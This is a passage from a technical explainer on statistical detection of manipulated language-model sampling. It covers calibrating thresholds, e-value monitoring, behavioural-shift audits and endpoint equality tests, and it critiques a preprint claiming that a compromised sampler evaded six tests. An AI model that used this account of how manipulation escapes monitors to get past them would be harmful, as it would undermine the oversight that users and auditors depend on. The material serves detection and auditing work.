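The factor 1.36 is $\sqrt{\ln(2/0.05)/2}$, which gives a false-alarm rate of 5%. For a rate of 1%, it rises to 1.63. If the checker compares the text with a known distribution, as with the probability integral transform, the 5% threshold is $1.36\sqrt{1/n}$ instead of the $1.36\sqrt{2/n}$ used for two samples of $n$ values each. The formula assumes that no values are tied. Raw ranks often are, so with them the test flags fewer honest texts than intended.

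The table compares this critical value with a fixed limit of 0.15.

| Tokens in each text | Critical value at 5% | Honest texts flagged by a limit of 0.15 |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.272 | 63% |
| 164 | 0.150 | 5% |
| 500 | 0.086 | 0.003% |
| 2,000 | 0.043 | practically none |

A limit of 0.15 on the KS statistic is right only for texts of about 164 tokens. At 50 tokens, it flags most honest texts. At 2,000 tokens, it hardly ever raises a false alarm, but it misses clearly detectable manipulations. For instance, lowering the temperature to 0.7 in the four-candidate example gives a KS statistic of about 0.089, which is twice the critical value for 2,000 tokens but well below 0.15.

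Other statistics depend on length differently, and no single correction works for all of them. The simplest solution is to cut every text, honest or suspect, to the same number of tokens. If that would discard too much text, the checker can calibrate the threshold separately for several ranges of length.

### One text, one observation

The critical value above also assumes that tokens are independent, but the tokens of one text share a subject and a style. In the earlier example, an honest sampler picked the rank-1 token in 72.5% of steps in one kind of text and 86% in a more predictable kind. Suppose honest texts are split evenly between the two kinds and each has 500 tokens. The average rank-1 share is then 79%, and a formula for independent tokens gives a standard deviation of 1.8 percentage points, but the actual standard deviation between texts is about 7 points. According to the formula,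 a threshold of 83.5% should flag 1% of honest texts, but it would flag nearly half of them.

The remedy is to compute one value per text and treat the text as the unit of analysis. Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues record whether each whole response contains a certain kind of mismatch, so they need no assumption about how its tokens depend on one another. A checker who estimates uncertainty by resampling should likewise draw whole texts, because shuffling individual tokens removes the dependence that the estimate must account for. This dependence affects $D$ less than rank shares, since the differences in $D$ are uncorrelated within an honest text, but the spread of $D$ still varies with the subject.

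Texts can also depend on one another. If the prompt accounts for most of the variation, ten answers to each of 100 prompts may behave more like 100 observations than 1,000. The checker should then resample prompts and keep all the answers to each one together.

If the suspect text's prompt is known, a cleaner solution is to generate all the baseline texts from that prompt. A suspect text sampled without manipulation is then interchangeable with the baseline texts, however unusual the prompt. Testing at the 1% level requires at least 99 new baseline texts for each suspect text.

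### Standard deviations and quantiles

Monitoring systems often raise an alarm when a value is more than two or three standard deviations from the mean. If the values for honest texts follow a bell curve, 2.3% of them are more than two standard deviations above the mean and 0.13% are more than three.

Most honest texts repeat very little and a few repeat a lot, so repetition rates do not follow a bell curve. Suppose they follow an exponential distribution with a mean of 0.5%, which also makes the standard deviation 0.5%. The upper two-sigma limit is then 1.5% and flags 5% of honest texts. The upper three-sigma limit is 2.0% and flags 1.8%, about 14 times as many as a bell curve predicts. The lower two-sigma limit is −0.5%, and a repetition rate cannot be negative, so this limit would never detect an undeclared repetition penalty. Setting the upper limit at the 99th percentile, which is 2.3%,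 flags 1% of honest texts.

Outliers distort the standard deviation further. If 99 of 100 baseline texts have a repetition rate near 0.5% and the last one loops and reaches 60%, the two-sigma limit jumps to about 13%, while the 95th percentile stays near 0.5%.

The checker must also decide which direction counts as extreme. For the KS statistic or a KL estimate, only large values are suspicious. With $D$, a checker who doesn't know whether to expect too low or too high a temperature has to test for both. In the example with 200 tokens and a temperature of 0.7, switching from a one-sided 1% test to a two-sided test with 0.5% on each side lowers the power from about 80% to about 70%. The two-sided test can also detect a temperature that is too high.

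With rank-based p-values, the two-sided version doubles the smaller of the two one-sided p-values, which raises the minimum baseline for a 1% test to 199 texts. Using the absolute value of $D$ instead requires only 99, but if the distribution is skewed, most of the false alarms come from the longer tail and the test is less sensitive on the other side.

### Several tests at once

Six independent tests, each with a false-alarm rate of 1%, together flag $1-0.99^6$, or 5.9%, of honest texts. The simplest fix, the Bonferroni correction, divides the permitted 1% among the tests, so each runs at 0.17%. This keeps the total false-alarm rate at or below 1% even if the tests are not independent. Setting a threshold at 0.17% requires about 600 honest texts.

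For closely related tests, this correction is stricter than necessary. As an extreme case, suppose all six tests measure $D$ on different scales, much as perplexity and average log-likelihood are one measurement on two scales. They always raise the alarm together, so their combined false-alarm rate is only 0.17%, and the share of texts they detect at a temperature of 0.7 falls from 80% to about 50%.

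The checker can avoid this loss by calibrating the combination itself. They use one set of honest texts to put all six statistics on a common scale, for example by converting each into a p-value, and then take the most extreme of the six for each text in a second honest set. They set the threshold from the distribution of these extreme values. This recovers nearly all the lost power if the tests are copies of one another, and gives a threshold close to Bonferroni's if they are independent. The same method works for any rule that produces one number per text, including a classifier trained on examples of a suspected manipulation, as long as the rule is fixed before calibration begins.

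Setting a threshold with a formula that assumes independent p-values is risky. Fisher's method, for example, adds the logarithms of the p-values and compares the total with a standard distribution. Six tests of one text violate the assumption because they use the same tokens. Tests of different texts also violate it if they share a baseline, since an unlucky baseline lowers all their p-values together. Bates and colleagues calculate the effect for large samples. With three times as many suspect texts as baseline texts, Fisher's method at a nominal 5% raises a false alarm 20.5% of the time. For the unluckiest tenth of baselines, the rate is above 71%. They also give a formula that corrects for the shared baseline.

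Another approach is to raise the alarm only if every test flags the text. Six independent tests at 1% would then almost never raise a false alarm. But if each has a power of 80%, all six flag only 26% of manipulated texts. If a manipulation has no effect on one of the statistics, that test still flags only 1% of texts, so the combination can flag no more than 1%. Loosening the tests has limited benefit, because each would have to flag 46% of honest texts to bring the combined false-alarm rate back up to 1%.

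### When manipulation is rare

A test with a low false-alarm rate can still raise mostly false alarms. Suppose 1 text in 10,000 is manipulated, and a test has a power of 90% and a false-alarm rate of 1%. Of a million texts, 100 are manipulated, and the test catches 90 of them. It also flags 9,999 of the 999,900 unmanipulated texts. Of the 10,089 alarms, 90 are correct, or about 0.9%.

To make half the alarms true without losing power, the checker would have to lower the false-alarm rate to 0.009%, and a rank-based p-value that small requires a baseline of about 11,000 texts. Bista and colleagues had an easier task because they assumed 2% of emails were malicious. With a false-alarm rate of 0.6%, about 78% of their alarms were true, but the classifier still flagged 58 legitimate emails in every 10,000.

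After an alarm, the checker can test another text from the same source. If this second test has the same error rates and also flags manipulation, the probability of manipulation rises from 0.9% to about 45%. This assumes that the manipulation affects both texts and that the two tests' errors are independent. The new text should answer a different prompt, because an odd prompt that caused one false alarm may well cause another.

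When testing many texts, the checker can also control the share of false alarms directly. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure sorts the p-values of all $m$ texts and finds the largest $k$ for which the $k$-th smallest p-value is at most $k\alpha/m$. It flags those $k$ texts, and on average at most a share $\alpha$ of the flagged texts are honest. Bates and colleagues prove that this still holds, on average over baselines, when the p-values are computed from the same baseline. But detecting rare manipulation still requires a large baseline. To flag a single text among 10,000 with $\alpha$ at 10%, the procedure needs a p-value of at most 0.00001, which requires a baseline of about 100,000 honest texts.

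### Continuous monitoring

A monitor that applies an independent 1% test every day has a 63% chance of raising at least one false alarm within 100 days. Repeating a test on accumulating data has a similar effect. *Who Drifted* (2026) examined a common alarm that tests recent evaluation scores against a baseline at the 5% level after every new score. When nothing had changed, this alarm still went off in 75% of the score sequences from one dataset and 67% from another. An alternative using e-values did so in 3%.

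*When Your Model Stops Working* (2026) defines an e-value as a nonnegative number whose average is at most 1 if the null hypothesis is true, whatever came before. The monitor multiplies the e-values as they arrive and raises an alarm when the product reaches $1/\alpha$. The likelihood ratio $L$ in the section on KL divergence is a product of this kind, with an alarm threshold of 20 for a false-alarm rate of 5%.

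Ville's inequality extends the guarantee for $L$ to every such product. The product can be read as the wealth of a gambler who starts with 1 dollar and whose bets are all fair or unfavourable when the sampler is honest. In that case, the gambler's average wealth never exceeds 1 dollar, even if they choose when to stop, so at most 5% of honest runs ever reach 20 dollars, however often the monitor checks.

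For example, suppose that a warning sign occurs in at most 10% of honest responses. The monitor multiplies its total by 4 whenever the sign occurs and by 2/3 whenever it doesn't. At a 10% rate, the average factor is 0.1 × 4 + 0.9 × 2/3 = 1. If a manipulation raises the rate to 40%, the total reaches 200, the threshold for a false-alarm rate of 0.5%, after about 17 responses.

Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues use a method of this form, with seven kinds of mismatch between a response and its replay as the warning signs. For each model, they use 125 honest responses to define the signs and another 125 to estimate how often each one occurs. Because such a small sample can be misleading, they replace each observed frequency with a cautious upper limit. By their formula, a sign that never occurred in the 125 responses is still treated as occurring in up to 5.6% of honest ones. A small baseline therefore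 reduces the test's power but doesn't raise the false-alarm rate. They allow 0.5% for the chance that a limit is too low and 0.5% for false alarms from the monitoring itself, so the alarm threshold is 200 and the total false-alarm rate is at most 1%.

In 1,000 simulated sequences of 250 honest responses per model, this monitor raised no false alarms. A rule that stopped at the first token it classed as dangerous flagged 98 to 100% of the honest sequences. The simulation drew each sequence from a limited pool of responses, so it is weaker evidence than 1,000 separate trials. Power varied widely between models and kinds of tampering, and the monitor missed some of the tampering entirely within 250 responses.

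A long honest period can delay detection. In the example with factors of 4 and 2/3, the total shrinks by about 20% per honest response. If the manipulation begins after 100 honest responses, the monitor needs roughly 90 manipulated responses to detect it instead of 17, because it first has to make up the loss. Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues reduce this problem by not betting until a sign has occurred more often than its limit allows.

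Continuous monitoring also misses more manipulated texts than a single test when the text is short. *Online LLM watermark detection via e-processes* (2026) applies e-values one token at a time, and the likelihood ratio could be used the same way to check for a temperature of 0.7. An alarm triggered when the ratio reaches 20 would detect roughly 60% of manipulated texts by token 120. The best test run only once, at token 120, detects about 80% with the same guarantee of at most 5% false alarms.

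### Audits of changed behaviour

Richter, He and colleagues (2024) used the betting method to check whether a model still behaves like an earlier version, in *An Auditing Test To Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models*. Their example is a regulator who certified a model and later has only ordinary access to the deployed one. The auditor sends the same prompts to both versions, and a separate program scores the answers on a trait such as toxicity. A small neural network, trained only on earlier answers, then bets on how the next pair of scores will differ. If the two versions behave identically, its bets are fair. Since both versions answer the same prompts, a change in subject matter affects them equally, and the auditor doesn't need a stored baseline.

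The researchers removed the safety training from three models in stages and compared the results with the originals. For Llama 3, the test detected even the least altered versions almost 80% of the time within 2,000 prompts. When they compared each original with itself, the false-alarm rate stayed below 5%, but they ran that comparison only 24 times per model, so each model had at most one false alarm. A test with a true false-alarm rate of 10% would do as well nearly 30% of the time, so the mathematical proof is better evidence for the 5% limit than the experiment.

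Another version of the test tolerates small changes. It divides every winning or losing factor by a constant, so that betting makes money in the long run only when the difference between the models exceeds a chosen size. In two cases its false-alarm rate exceeded 5%, with 3 false alarms in 24 runs. A test with a true false-alarm rate of 5% would produce at least that many about 12% of the time. But this version also depends on an estimate of how far apart the two models are, and an error in that estimate could raise the false-alarm rate.

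For one audit, Richter and colleagues set the tolerance to the difference in toxicity between Llama 3 and the same model with other sampling settings, including a temperature of 1.2 instead of 0.7. That is reasonable for detecting changes in the model, but an auditor of samplers would be tolerating the kind of change they want to find. They would need a tolerance of zero and a score, such as $D$ or the frequency of a particular word, that responds to the suspected manipulation. Richter and colleagues add that their test is not designed for isolated changes, such as a backdoor that ordinary prompts never trigger.

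## What did six tests that raised no alarm prove?

In a preprint from May 2026, researchers describe a compromised sampler that favoured chosen words in watermarked text. They ran six statistical tests on the text, none of which raised an alarm, and concluded that tests on the text alone cannot expose this kind of manipulation. That conclusion would also apply to the tests described above, since the six are versions of them. But the preprint gives neither a false-alarm rate nor a measure of power, and without both, a missing alarm means little.

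Most of the experiments used Qwen2-7B-Instruct, a small open model, with a green-list watermark of the kind designed by Kirchenbauer and colleagues. Under each condition, the model wrote a 2,000-token answer to each of three finance prompts. The researchers compared the manipulated text with unmanipulated text that had the same watermark. They also tried three other ways of altering text: replacing individual tokens, having the model paraphrase its own answer, and hiding instructions in the prompt.

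| Test | Alarm above | Manipulated sampler | Share of threshold | Token editing | Paraphrasing | Prompt injection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| KS statistic of the ranks | 0.15 | 0.072 | 48% | 0.170 | 0.082 | 0.091 |
| KL divergence | 0.774 | 0.223 | 29% | 1.122 | 0.416 | 0.506 |
| Perplexity | 2σ | 1.064 | 53% | 5.055 | 4.098 | 3.587 |
| Entropy | 2σ | 0.168 | 8% | 2.581 | 1.264 | 1.529 |
| 4-gram repetition rate | 0.30 | 0.254 | 85% | 0.028 | 0.012 | 0.042 |
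| Log-likelihood | 2σ | 1.111 | 56% | 2.614 | 2.176 | 2.057 |
| Alarms | | 0 | | 5 | 2 | 2 |

A second variant of the manipulation also raised no alarm. Its KS statistic was 0.077 and its repetition rate 0.265.

### Six tests, five measurements

Perplexity and log-likelihood are the same quantity on two scales, so the six tests make only five different measurements. Paraphrasing and prompt injection set off only those two alarms, so the difference between no alarms and two alarms was a single measurement out of range. On the log-likelihood scale it was only just out of range, at 2.18 and 2.06 against a limit of 2. Token editing, by contrast, moved four different measurements past their limits. The repetition test raised no alarm for any text, so the experiment gives no evidence that it can detect anything at a limit of 0.30.

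The suite also doesn't test the difference between surprisal and entropy, although it measures something close to both. In the manipulated text, log-likelihood shifted by 1.1 standard deviations and entropy by only 0.17. If "entropy" here means the model's entropy, subtracting it would remove the variation in log-likelihood that comes from how predictable the subject is. That is probably much of the ordinary variation, so the same shift might then have stood out clearly. Radvand and colleagues found the difference far more reliable than either measure alone.

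### Thresholds without a false-alarm rate

The researchers do not explain how they chose the six thresholds or report how many honest watermarked texts would exceed them. Mistral's *Keyrings and TextOrca*, which presents a watermark and a detector for it, reports a detection rate of 91 to 95% at a false-alarm rate of 0.1%. Recognising a watermark is a different task from finding a manipulated sampler, but a reader can use those two figures together to judge how much the absence of an alarm proves.

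The limit of 0.15 on the KS statistic is too high for texts this long. For two samples of 2,000 independent tokens, the textbook critical value at a false-alarm rate of 1% is 0.052, and the manipulated text's 0.072 is well above it. Chance alone would produce a gap that large in about 6 of 100,000 comparisons. By this standard, the test detected the manipulation, but the researchers recorded a miss.

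A KS statistic of 0.072 is not enough to claim a detection, because tokens in a text are not independent. If 2,000 of them carry only as much information as about 1,000 independent ones, 0.072 is right at the 1% limit. Honest answers can also differ in how predictable their subject matter is, which alone can produce a gap larger than 0.072. Comparing honest watermarked answers with one another would settle the question. A value of 0.072 is a detection if their KS statistics rarely exceed 0.05, but not if they often reach 0.08.

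The KL reading is harder to interpret because the researchers do not specify which distributions they compared. If 0.223 nats is the divergence between next-token distributions, the manipulation is very large, and the best possible test could detect it within about 14 tokens. The threshold of 0.774 would then be higher than the divergence produced by a sampler that never picks a token to which the model assigns a probability of one half. If 0.223 is the divergence between rank histograms, it is still large, because with the 50 ranks allowed by the declared top-k setting, chance would add only about 0.025 nats at this length. If it is the divergence between word counts, chance could easily account for all of it.

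The preprint gives what it calls F-ratios for perplexity, entropy and log-likelihood in units of σ. This is puzzling because an F-ratio is normally one variance divided by another, while σ measures a distance from the mean. The researchers also do not state which texts they used to calculate σ. If they used the three baseline answers, the estimate is very rough. When honest texts follow a bell curve with a known mean and σ, 4.6% of them lie more than two standard deviations from the mean. With a mean and σ estimated from three texts, about 23% of new honest texts would appear to do so.

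Repetition came closest to raising an alarm, at 0.847 of its threshold. At a rate of 25.4%, about 507 of the 1,997 4-grams in a text have already occurred in it. The researchers report that the highest ratio of reading to threshold was 0.555 and the median was 0.408, but in their table the highest is repetition's 0.847 and the median of the six ratios is about 0.51.

The manipulated text was also at least six times as repetitive as any of the comparison texts. The rate for prompt injection, 4.2%, is the most useful comparison because that text comes straight from the model, whereas editing or paraphrasing can break up repeated phrases. If honest watermarked answers also repeat about 4% of their 4-grams, a calibrated limit would probably have caught the manipulation. But a small model writing 2,000 tokens can fall into loops without manipulation, so the honest rate, which the researchers do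 not give, might also be close to 25%.

Three texts would be too few to show that a test has no power, even if the thresholds were perfectly calibrated. A test that catches 63% of manipulated texts would still miss all three about 5% of the time.

### Which text raised no alarm?

The preprint's most striking result comes from a different set of measurements, in which the share of chosen words rose from 22.1% in ordinary text to 61.5% and the watermark became much easier to detect. The six tests probably did not examine that text.

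The watermark score shows why. If a text has $n$ tokens, of which $G$ are green, and the green list contains a share $\gamma$ of the vocabulary, the standard score is

$$z = \frac{G-\gamma n}{\sqrt{n\,\gamma(1-\gamma)}}$$

The watermark score is the number of standard deviations by which the count of green tokens exceeds the count expected in unmarked text. In the run with the large rise in chosen words, the score went from 22.99 to 55.61. For the six tests, the researchers describe the same model, watermark, text length and strength of manipulation, but report that the score rose only from 22.03 to 25.55. The table of test results still lists the watermark as 2.419 times as strong as before, which is the ratio from the first run, while the text beside the table gives 1.169.

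The table and the text disagree even more about the second variant. The ratio is 1.143 in the table, meaning the watermark became slightly stronger, but 0.125 in the text, meaning it nearly disappeared. According to the text, the higher figure comes from a stronger manipulation, but according to the note under the table, all the table's readings come from the weaker one.

The scores do not fit the described watermark either. According to the preprint, half the vocabulary was on the green list. A text of 2,000 tokens could then score at most 44.7, with every token green, so the reported score of 55.61 is impossible. The researchers also report that 78.9% of the tokens in that run were green. If the green list held a quarter of the vocabulary, that share would give a score of 55.7, almost exactly the reported one. Another run had 46.0% green tokens and a score of 21.65, which also fits a list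 of that size. The researchers describe 46% as close to what a random split would give, but with a quarter of the vocabulary on the list, a random split would give 25%.

Converting the scores into shares of green tokens shows that the green share rose from about 47% to 79% in the run with the large rise in chosen words. In the run that the paper links to the six tests, it rose by only three or four percentage points, whether the green list held a quarter of the vocabulary or half. The researchers do not report how often the chosen words occurred in that run. The text that raised no alarm may therefore have been much less altered than the text with 61.5% chosen words.

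Perplexity has a similar problem. For paraphrasing, the table gives a deviation of 4.098σ and the text 575.82σ. For token editing, the table gives 5.055σ and the text about 5 million σ. All four values exceed the 2σ limit, so the number of alarms stays the same, but values that differ by a factor of a million cannot come from the same calculation. No revised version resolving these differences, and no independent replication, seems to have appeared.

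### A watermark that is too strong

The researchers count any increase in the watermark score as a success for the manipulation, because the text still passes as watermarked. But a checker who knows how strong the watermark should be can also raise an alarm when the score is too high. If tokens were independent, the scores of honest 2,000-token texts with this watermark would vary by little more than 1, so the checker would easily notice a rise from 23 to 56.

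The run that scored 25.55 is less clear. Its score is above all four baseline scores in the preprint for the same model, watermark and length, which lie between 21.48 and 22.99. But four honest values cannot produce a p-value below 0.2, so the result justifies collecting more honest texts rather than raising an alarm.

None of the six tests checks whether a watermark is genuine. Gloaguen, Jovanović and colleagues (2024), in *Discovering Spoofing Attempts on Language Model Watermarks*, propose a statistical method for telling genuinely watermarked text from text in which an unauthorised third party has forged the watermark. Their method might not work on a compromised sampler, because in that case the provider's own software applies the watermark.

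### Independence from the watermark

The preprint also gives a theoretical reason why the tests raised no alarm. The researchers argue that the manipulation acts independently of the watermark and therefore leaves no trace in any statistic of the text.

To check the independence, they varied the watermark's strength over five settings and recorded how often the chosen words occurred. The correlation was 0.577, with a p-value of 0.309, and they took the lack of significance as confirmation of independence. With five data points, a correlation must exceed 0.878 to be significant at the 5% level. An approximate 95% confidence interval around 0.577 runs from about −0.6 to 0.97, so the data are compatible with both no relationship and an almost perfect one.

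If the independence is real after all, the watermark score carries no information about the chosen words. A checker could still count those words, because the count does not involve the watermark.

### Counting the words

A checker who knows or suspects which words the sampler favours can easily detect the large rise in their share. In 2,000 tokens, an increase from 22.1% to 61.5% means 1,230 favoured words instead of 442. Grouping all tokens into favoured words and others gives a KL divergence of 0.36 nats per token, so by the Chernoff–Stein formula the best test needs about nine tokens for a false-alarm rate of 5%. This assumes that the percentages are shares of all tokens. If they refer to only one step in ten, the test needs about 84 of the 2,000 tokens.

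A checker who does not know which words to check can test every word in the vocabulary, but must account for the number of tests. *Critical biblical studies via word frequency analysis* (2024) does this with a two-step method by Kipnis and Donoho to compare the authorship of biblical texts.

The first step gives each word a p-value. If two texts are equally long and their words come from the same source, each occurrence of a word is equally likely to be in either text. A word that occurs 12 times should then be divided between the texts like 12 coin tosses. If it is split 10 to 2, its p-value is about 0.04, the probability of a split at least that uneven.

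The second step, called Higher Criticism, checks whether there are more small p-values than chance would produce. With $N$ words and $p_{(i)}$ as the $i$-th smallest p-value, one common form is

$$\mathrm{HC} = \max_{i}\;\sqrt{N}\;\frac{i/N-p_{(i)}}{\sqrt{\frac{i}{N}\left(1-\frac{i}{N}\right)}}$$

where $i$ runs over the smaller p-values only. For honest text, the $i$-th smallest p-value should be about $i/N$, and the numerator stays near zero. Suppose the checker tests 1,000 words and 25 of them have p-values of 0.01 or less, where chance would produce about 10. The expression is then about 3.0 at $i = 25$. A Bonferroni correction at the 5% level would look only for a single word with a p-value below 0.00005 and might find none.

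The method suits cases where a few unknown words each carry a little of the evidence. *Higher Criticism for Discriminating Word-Frequency Tables and Testing Authorship* (2019) applies it to the Federalist Papers, essays from the 1780s, 12 of which could be by either Alexander Hamilton or James Madison. The two men used only a few of the thousands of words at different rates, and no single word is enough to settle who wrote a disputed essay. *Higher Criticism to Compare Two Large Frequency Tables* (2020) develops the theory for moderately strong differences in a small, unknown part of the vocabulary. A sampler that favours a secret list of words would produce differences of this kind.

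If the rise from 22.1 to 61.5% were spread evenly over 20 words, each would occur about 22 times in the honest text and 61 times in the manipulated one, which gives a p-value of roughly 0.00002. If the texts contain 500 different words, the Bonferroni limit at the 5% level is 0.0001, so each of the 20 words would raise the alarm on its own. If the rise were spread over 200 words instead, each would go from about 2 occurrences to 6. No single word's counts would be convincing, and the checker would have to look for an excess of small p-values, as Higher Criticism does.

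However, words in real text do not behave like coin tosses. One honest answer about investments may mention Bitcoin 30 times, while another never does. This makes the p-values from the first step too small, so a threshold based on theory would raise many false alarms. The checker has to calibrate the Higher Criticism score on pairs of honest texts, as it would any other statistic.

The subject of a text strongly affects its word counts, as studies of language models' effect on scientific writing show. *Delving into LLM-assisted writing in biomedical publications through excess vocabulary* (2024) searched for words that had become unexpectedly common, without a list chosen in advance. It projected each word's 2024 frequency from its frequencies in 2021 and 2022, then compared that with the actual figure. The excess words of 2024 were almost all stylistic, which the paper links to the use of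 language models. But the same method also flags "ebola" for 2015, at 9.9 times its projected frequency, and "zika" for 2017, at 40.4 times. A monitor that compares this month's answers with last month's could likewise report a manipulated sampler when the cause was a news event.

*What Are LLMs Doing to Scientific Communication?* (2026) reports a significant change in 9,353 of 71,993 words since the introduction of ChatGPT. To separate style from subject, the researchers also compared older texts with versions paraphrased by a language model. The May preprint also used matched texts, running the same prompts with and without the manipulation. This design would have suited a word-count test, but the suite did not include one.

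### What the researchers do claim

The researchers limit their claim to statistical tests of the text. They acknowledge that checks on the software and hardware could reveal the compromised component itself, and that they tested only three open models on a single graphics processor. They also warn that a watermark is not evidence that nobody has interfered with the content. A watermark detector checks only for the watermark, so it can miss manipulation that is easy to detect by other means.

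The researchers are also right that stricter thresholds cause more false alarms. Lowering the KS limit from 0.15 to 0.07 would have caught the manipulated text, but it would also have flagged some honest texts. They also argue that any threshold low enough to catch the manipulation would fail, because manipulated and honest texts come from statistically equivalent processes. But the processes are not equivalent if the manipulated one uses the chosen words much more often. The researchers could have measured how many extra false alarms a lower limit would cause.

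The result shows that a monitor using these six tests and these limits would have missed the manipulation, which is useful to know for anyone who relies on such a monitor. The researchers write that the strongest forms of the manipulation raise the watermark score noticeably, but elsewhere in the preprint they state that an attacker could increase its strength freely without being noticed.

### The companion paper

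A companion paper from June 2026 applies the same manipulation to credit assessments and investment advice, with 50 prompts for each, and again reports that none of six tests raised an alarm. Its main theoretical argument is that a manipulator can make the KL divergence between manipulated and honest text as small as they like, so detection takes an impractical amount of text.

The mathematics is correct, since a sampler that changes almost nothing leaves almost no evidence. But the divergence must be at least as large as the change in word frequencies implies. In the credit assessments, favourable words made up 1.2% of watermarked text without the manipulation and 2.2% with it. Sorting words into favourable and other gives a divergence of 0.0034 nats per token, so a checker who knows the favourable words needs about 880 tokens to detect the manipulation at a false-alarm rate of 5%. For investment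 advice, the share rose from 1.3% to 2.5%, and about 680 tokens are enough.

Even a single answer gives some evidence of whether sampling was manipulated. At these shares, a 500-token credit assessment would contain on average about 6 favourable words if honest and 11 if manipulated. If tokens were independent, a test that raised an alarm at 11 or more favourable words would flag about 4% of honest texts and 54% of manipulated ones. Honest assessments of strong and weak companies would differ more than this calculation allows, so a real test would have to compare answers about the same company.

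The paper's own figures do not show that detection requires impractically long texts. In its worked example, the upper limit on the divergence is 0.68 nats per token, not 0.41. The researchers also treat divergences below 0.5 nats as hard to detect, but by the Chernoff–Stein formula, which they use, about six tokens are enough at 0.5 nats and a false-alarm rate of 5%. The actual divergence could be much smaller than the upper limit, but a manipulation near that limit would be detectable within a sentence.

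The measured word rates are also hard to reconcile. One table gives a rate of 2.2% for manipulated credit assessments, while another gives 22.0% for the same task, model and type of watermark. The second table compares the manipulation with paraphrasing, token editing and prompt injection, and reports the alarms. The researchers do not explain the tenfold difference. In a later experiment, they describe 23.9% as indistinguishable from a natural rate of 25%. They take the 25% from the size of the green list, which has no obvious connection with how often favourable words occur. If the natural rate were 25%, the 22.0% in the comparison that raised no alarms would not be an increase.

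## What do many responses show that a single text cannot?

If "yes" and "no" are equally likely answers to a question, a single answer cannot reveal a manipulated sampler that always picks "yes". But if a checker asks the question 20 times and gets "yes" every time, chance is a poor explanation, because an unmanipulated sampler would produce that result in only about one in a million sets of 20 answers.

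A finished text contains only one draw from each next-token distribution. Repeating a prompt gives many draws from the same distribution, at least for the first token, before the responses diverge. The checker can send the same prompts to a trusted copy of the declared model and use a two-sample test to check whether both sets of responses come from the same distribution. The service doesn't have to provide probabilities, and the checker doesn't need to know in advance which words to look for.

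### Measuring agreement between responses

Two honest responses of 50 tokens are rarely identical, so comparing how often each whole response occurs would take a huge number of requests. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, measure partial agreement instead. Their measure of similarity, the Hamming kernel, is the number of positions at which two responses have the same token. The checker averages it over all pairs of responses from the service, over all pairs from the reference model, and over all pairs with one response from each, always comparing answers to the same prompt. The test statistic is an estimate of the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD):

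$$\mathrm{MMD} = \bar k_{\text{service}} + \bar k_{\text{reference}} - 2\,\bar k_{\text{between}}$$

If both sets come from the same distribution, the three averages are about equal and the MMD is near zero. Suppose every response is a single token from the four-candidate example. Two honest responses match with probability 0.5² + 0.3² + 0.15² + 0.05² = 0.365. Two responses sampled at temperature 0.7 match with probability 0.439, and an honest response matches one sampled at temperature 0.7 with probability 0.3965. The MMD is therefore 0.365 + 0.439 − 2 × 0.3965 = 0.011.

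To test whether an MMD value is larger than chance would produce, the checker can pool all the responses, split them at random into two new sets, and recalculate the MMD. Repeating this many times produces the baseline for the rank-based p-value. A checker with plenty of computing power can instead build the baseline by drawing both sets from the reference model many times.

The kernel only compares how often each token occurs at each position. If half the honest responses are "buy gold" and half are "sell silver", a manipulated sampler could instead produce "buy silver" half the time and "sell gold" the other half. Each word would still occur just as often at each position, so the MMD would be zero however many responses the checker collected.

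### Power against altered versions

For most of their experiments, Gao and colleagues used sets of 25 prompts, each asking for the continuation of a Wikipedia paragraph in one of five languages. They drew an average of 10 responses per prompt from each side, with 50 tokens per response and a temperature of 1. At a false-alarm rate of 5%, the median power was 77.4%, but it varied widely between models:

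| Model | Green-list watermark | 4-bit compression | 8-bit compression |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3 8B | 100% | 93% | 79% |
| Llama-3.1 8B | 62% | 100% | 8% |
| Llama-3.1 70B | 54% | 100% | 100% |
| Mistral 7B | 72% | 89% | 30% |
| Gemma-2 9B | 43% | 12% | 6% |

For Gemma-2 9B, the test flagged the 8-bit version no more often than the original. The watermark column is the most relevant to manipulated sampling, because an undeclared green list makes a group of words more likely at every step. The researchers also changed the temperature from 1 to 0.5 or 1.5, and the test caught 97 to 100% of these cases. These are large changes, and the researchers report no results for smaller ones.

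Many services return text rather than tokens, so the checker has to compare characters. For Llama-3 8B, this lowered the test's power to detect 4-bit compression from 93% to 38%. Using 50 responses per prompt raised it to 100%. Even with characters, the test had 100% power to detect a model from another family. But when the reference was Llama-3.1 70B and the responses came from the 8B version, the test caught the substitution only 53% of the time.

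### An audit of 31 endpoints

In the summer of 2024, Gao and colleagues used the test on 31 endpoints, each a company's version of one of four Llama models. They counted either 32-bit or 16-bit precision as acceptable, so they flagged an endpoint only if its responses differed from those of both reference versions. Eleven of the 31 failed, including all four of Amazon's and all four of Perplexity's. Each audit cost less than a dollar.

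Given the start of an entry about a book of interviews with horror film-makers, Perplexity named the same publisher and year, 1988, in all three sample responses, while the reference model's responses varied. Any one of Perplexity's responses would have looked normal on its own. The researchers suggest that Perplexity's version had lower entropy. A lower temperature could explain this, but so could a different model or hidden instructions, and a failed test only establishes that the responses differ.

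A pass is weaker evidence than it may seem. When the researchers put watermarked copies of the four models through the same procedure, it flagged them in only 6 to 50% of runs. (Liang co-founded Together AI, whose endpoints all passed. The researchers disclose this and state that no audited provider saw the work before publication.)

### One response per prompt

The kernel test sends the same prompt several times, so a service could recognise the pattern and treat those requests differently. Zhu and colleagues' rank-based uniformity test sends each prompt to the service only once and compensates by drawing 100 responses per prompt from the reference model.

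The checker scores each of the 101 responses by the average log-rank of its tokens under the reference model, then finds the position of the service's response among the other 100. If 73 of the 100 reference responses score lower and none tie with it, its position is 0.73. If there are ties, the checker adds a random fraction of the tied share.

If the service uses the declared model and settings, its response comes from the same distribution as the other 100, so it is equally likely to take any place among the 101. Across many prompts, the positions then spread evenly between 0 and 1, as with the probability integral transform. A lower temperature would make the service's tokens more probable than usual and push the positions towards 0.

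Zhu and colleagues check the spread with the Cramér–von Mises statistic. For $n$ prompts with positions sorted from lowest to highest, it is

$$W = \sum_{i=1}^{n}\left(a_i - \frac{i-0.5}{n}\right)^2 + \frac{1}{12n}$$

where $a_i$ is the $i$-th smallest position. The statistic adds up the squared gaps between the observed positions and evenly spaced ones, whereas the KS statistic uses only the largest gap.

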